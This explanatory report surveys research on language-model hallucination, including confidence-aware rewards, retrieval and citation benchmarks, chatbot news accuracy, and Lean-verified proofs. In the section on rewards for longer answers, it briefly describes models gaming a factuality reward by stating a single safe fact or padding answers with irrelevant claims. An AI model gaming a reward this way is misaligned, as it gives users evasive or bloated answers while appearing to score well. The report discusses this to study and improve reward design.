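Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-hop questions with supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. They tested it on the same kind of question and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

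| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on the training task, largely because the model became more accurate, though it remained overconfident. It made calibration worse on other tasks. The reward that included confidence improved calibration on both kinds of task with almost no loss of accuracy. But on the other tasks, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so a user who accepted only answers above a confidence threshold would often get answers that should have been withheld.

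### Rewards for longer answers

Grading is harder when the answer is a biography or an explanation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) uses a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one by web search. If the reward is only the share of claims that are true, a model can get the maximum reward by stating one safe fact. Also rewarding the number of true claims lets the model pad its answer with irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law.

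Their final reward combines accuracy, detail and quality. For an answer with $F$ true claims out of $T$, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if another model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. Across six benchmarks, training with this reward lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points while the number of true claims rose by 23%. The quality of the answers, as a model judged it, did not decline.

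Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared five rewards more systematically. For each question they drew up a list of key points that a useful answer should cover. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| What the reward counts | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
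| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, amount of detail, preference | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Support and key points | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Support, key points, preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

A reward for support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, partly because the model wrote less. A reward for key points alone had the opposite effect. The contrast overstates the difference in accuracy, because one unsupported sentence fails the whole answer, so longer answers are more likely to fail. On the rough assumption that errors are independent, about 91% of claims were supported before training, 93% with the reward for support, and 94% with the reward for key points.

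In one test, which asked for closed-book biographies, the share of fully supported answers stayed close to zero whichever reward the researchers used. They attribute this to the models knowing too little about the people, which training on other questions could not fix.

### Is reasoning training or the reward responsible?

Hallucination rates have risen in some newer reasoning models and fallen in others. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%). When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the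 reasoning version had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's. That test used prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web search available, so its figures are not comparable with the PersonQA results.

Among open models, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated 10 percentage points more in long answers than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training. QwQ-32B hallucinated 13 points more than Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that training concentrated on mathematics and code caused the increases. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning.

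Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually increases hallucination. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, one study found that fine-tuning on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning. Comparing released models can't resolve this, because they differ in their data and in several stages of training.

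The experiment by Wei and colleagues is better evidence because it changed only the reward. With the same algorithm, one reward raised Llama's rate of wrong answers from 53% to 63%, while the other lowered it to 21%. The results on stated confidence are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning therefore has no fixed effect on factual reliability, at least in models of this size, and whether a model becomes more or less willing to guess depends largely on the reward.

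The reward is not the only influence, however. The reasoning models that abstained less in AbstentionBench were trained to imitate written reasoning and received no reward themselves. Li and Ng also found more hallucination in models trained to imitate R1. These models may have copied habits that outcome rewards had produced in R1, or the style of long, confident reasoning may make models less likely to abstain. The three-way reward still depends only on the final answer. It should train a model when to answer, but a reasoning trace containing a false statement would still earn credit if it ended correctly.

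Today's leading reasoning models vary just as widely. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 is far more likely than Gemini 4 Carbon to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Reasoning training is evidently compatible with both high and low rates of such errors, although the scores do not show how much of the difference comes from the rewards each company used.

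## Systems that search for evidence or have their reasoning checked

Developers can also make a system more reliable by connecting the model to other programs, without changing the model itself. A chatbot with web search can look up a fact instead of recalling it, and a proof checker can reject invalid steps in a model's mathematics. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the system no longer relies only on the model's parameters to supply facts and check reasoning.

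### What search changes

Retrieval means finding documents for a model to answer from. A program turns the user's question into a search query, collects passages that share words with it or have similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. In many chatbots the model writes the query itself and can search again after reading the results. The model then predicts its answer from a context that includes the passages. If one of them states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model only has to repeat it, which is much easier than recalling it. In the test on pairs of similar scientists, most models made no errors once the prompt included profiles of both.

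Search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. GPT-5 answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the reference answers are wrong.

A system with search can still miss the right page or find one that contains a mistake. The model may also have the right page in its prompt and misstate it, or answer from memory instead. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

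Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested whether the facts a model has memorized interfere with its use of evidence. They pretrained pairs of small models on the same texts, but for one model in each pair they replaced most names with placeholders such as "PERSON184", so that it learned almost no facts about particular people or places. They replaced names in the test questions and passages the same way and restored them afterwards. When both models in a pair could use retrieved Wikipedia passages, the one trained on placeholders answered 44.9% of a set of search-engine questions correctly and abstained on 19%, while the ordinary one answered 35.7% correctly and abstained on 11%.

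Both models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective alone does not determine how well a model uses evidence. However, the largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned all of them for each task, so the gain may not carry over to large chatbots.

### Citations that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests whether a chatbot's claims match its cited sources over several turns of conversation. It has 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The instructions require the chatbot to cite a source for every factual claim.

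For all subjects except programming, an automated judge splits the answers into separate claims, looks for each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In programming, the judge flags any response that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. To save money, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 questions on each non-programming subject and checked up to five claims per response. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages.

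| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

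Search was much better at preventing wrong references than at preventing misstated ones. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's share of wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cannot open a paper may have seen only a title and a summary, and has to guess the details. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias. This may explain why GPT-5.2 misstated more sources when searching.

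These rates count true statements with the wrong citation as hallucinations, so they do not measure how often the models were wrong about the world. The questions are also deliberately about obscure details, and the models are about a year old. But users expect to find a claim in the source cited for it, and even with search, the better of these two systems failed to meet that expectation about 30% of the time.

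Hallucinations became more common in later turns, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, the effect that Sinha and colleagues found when they put mistakes into a model's earlier answers.

A separate test used 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often when the work was invented. This fits the mechanism that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a slightly familiar name can suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

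### Questions about the news

A model cannot recall events that happened after its training, so questions about the news mainly test how well it searches. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. The questions came from BBC reports published the same day in six languages. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were right. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, though it had also written the questions. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

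Each question had five options, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. With search switched off, the models still answered 51% to 61% correctly, which suggests that the options made the right answer much easier to guess. When the chatbots had to answer one day's questions in their own words, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by two of the researchers, explains the 1,497 wrong answers. For 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found relevant material, and for 32.7% it had answered from a different source on the same topic. When it found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer. That accuracy looks much better than the HalluHard results, but choosing one detail from five options is easier than writing several paragraphs in which every sentence has to match its citation.

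One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language site that gave 10% to 12% and answered 10%. Accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, about ten points below the next-lowest language, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

False premises caused a much larger drop. The researchers altered one detail in each of a set of questions about US and Canadian news, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Noticing the error did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok flagged 59% but found the correct facts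 more often.

Studies of complete answers report more errors. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% contained major factual errors. EBU researchers noted that the share of answers to the BBC's questions with a significant problem had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier study.

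In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's contained at least one false claim.

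These figures are compatible with high accuracy on single questions, because a long answer has many chances to be wrong. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 97.5% chance of being true, about 40% of such answers will contain at least one false claim. Some of the false claims counted in these figures were small errors, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars.

### The same question on different days

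A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next, because it chooses words partly at random and its search results change. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which makes about 1,500 answers per chatbot if none was missed. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

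Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped answering coherently. More often, chatbots gave an outdated rule or figure as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake every day, so consistency is weak evidence that its answers are correct.

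In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims that its reporters were about to debunk, then asked again after publishing the article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, but the error rate can't be calculated because there is no matching total of questions asked. Most errors involved fake or mislabelled images and videos. For example, several models identified an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission.

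The published fact checks often led to corrected answers, but not always. Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers about the picture of the Earth and cited Full Fact's article, while two other Gemini models still described it as real. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then stated that he was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. Some of the articles debunking the claims were online by then, so the retest does not show how the chatbot on the website would have answered earlier.

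Chatbots did better on established propaganda than in Full Fact's trial, probably because search can find a correction only after somebody has written one. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

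### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs that a computer can verify. Each step must either apply one of a few basic logical rules or use a theorem that Lean has already checked, and every condition of that theorem must be met. A small program called the kernel checks the steps without assigning probabilities, so it rejects a step that is plausible but invalid.

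Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so let $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$. The proof has to supply a whole number whose double is $a + b$. If it supplies $k + m$, Lean must confirm that

$$2k + 2m = 2(k+m)$$

which follows from a rule of arithmetic in its library. If the author makes a sign error and supplies $k - m$, Lean has to confirm that $2k + 2m = 2(k-m)$. This is false unless $m$ is zero, so the proof fails at that line.

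Lean cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. If someone defined "even" incorrectly, Lean would still accept a correct proof about the wrong numbers. People still have to read the definitions and the theorem statement and check that the proof assumes nothing extra, but they don't have to follow the proof itself.

This matters most for proofs that are too long to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several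 independent checks, as it recorded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks, which also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

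OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 shows what can happen without such a check. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reported that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest themselves. The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, a figure that covers only errors found within a day.

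The release also gives little information about how often the model is right. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the manuscripts cover about 9% of them. These counts don't show whether the model reported that it could not solve the others or wrote incorrect proofs.

### Whether the reliability comes from the checker

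Kambhampati argues that a language model cannot guarantee correctness, so any guarantee must come from an outside verifier. He recommends a loop in which the model proposes an answer, the verifier checks it and reports any faults, and the model tries again until an answer passes. Others reply that models now produce long, correct derivations, and that the verifier only confirms work the model has already done correctly.

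A simple calculation shows how much each side has right. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average attempts with a perfect checker | Accepted answers correct, perfect checker | Accepted answers correct, if the checker passes 10% of wrong ones |
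|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 9.2% |

Kambhampati is right that the guarantee of correctness comes from the checker, because a perfect checker accepts only correct answers, however poor the model is. But a checker cannot find a proof. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce a valid one, so the existence of these proofs is strong evidence of the models' ability.

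The word "only" in the reply is still doubtful for very long proofs. Even at one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of getting 17 million lines right would be about 4 in 100 million. Claude must either have made errors far less often or have corrected them along the way, and Lean makes correction practical by showing where a proof fails. We can't tell from a finished proof how many failed attempts came before it. Measuring the reliability of the model itself requires a test that counts every answer and doesn't tell the model whether it is right until the end.

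### Physics calculations without a verifier

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. The problems apply known techniques to new cases and do not require a breakthrough. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. AI agents worked without human hints, and the researchers graded only the final answers, which were numbers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and tools for writing and running code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

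One problem concerned a black string, an extended relative of a black hole, in a four-dimensional spacetime. The expected solution was to find a paper on a five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to do this.

Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 92%. Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have effectively memorised large parts of the literature. The models also used those formulas correctly in long calculations. This is good evidence that a system built on a text predictor can store, recall and reason with specialised knowledge. Not every model can do this, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54% with internet access and 50% without.

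With only 50 problems, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that answers had leaked. A correct number also does not prove that the argument behind it was sound, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, emphasises. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key allows for the different choices the agents made.

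The agents had no verifier to approve their answers, but an agent can make some checks during a calculation. It can run the equations numerically or compare its result with a simpler case whose answer is known.

### Why most everyday facts have no such checker

Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but most everyday facts do not follow from anything more basic. Suppose a model has to say whether Australia's capital lies north or south of Sydney. Given that the capital is Canberra, and that Canberra is at 35.3 degrees south and Sydney at 33.9, Lean could confirm that the capital is further south. It could not confirm those premises, which someone would have to check against a map or a law.

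A trusted database can supply some premises, but it covers only what people have entered, and entries can go out of date. It also helps only if a program can match a sentence to the right entry, which is easy for a claim about a capital city but hard for one about what a court decided or why a treatment works. Sources also sometimes disagree, as they did about the share of Indian sailors. Programming is a partial exception, because running the code will usually expose a call to a function that doesn't exist.

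For most facts, the nearest substitute is a judge like the one in HalluHard, a language model with search. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The humans needed about ten hours for some 120 claims, so nobody could check every chatbot conversation by hand.

Even a fallible judge could remove many errors. If 70% of a system's claims are supported, and a judge passes all of those and 10% of the rest, about 96% of the remaining claims will be supported. The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge is most likely to be misled by the same plausible details that misled the model. The judge would also approve any false statement the model had copied accurately from its source.
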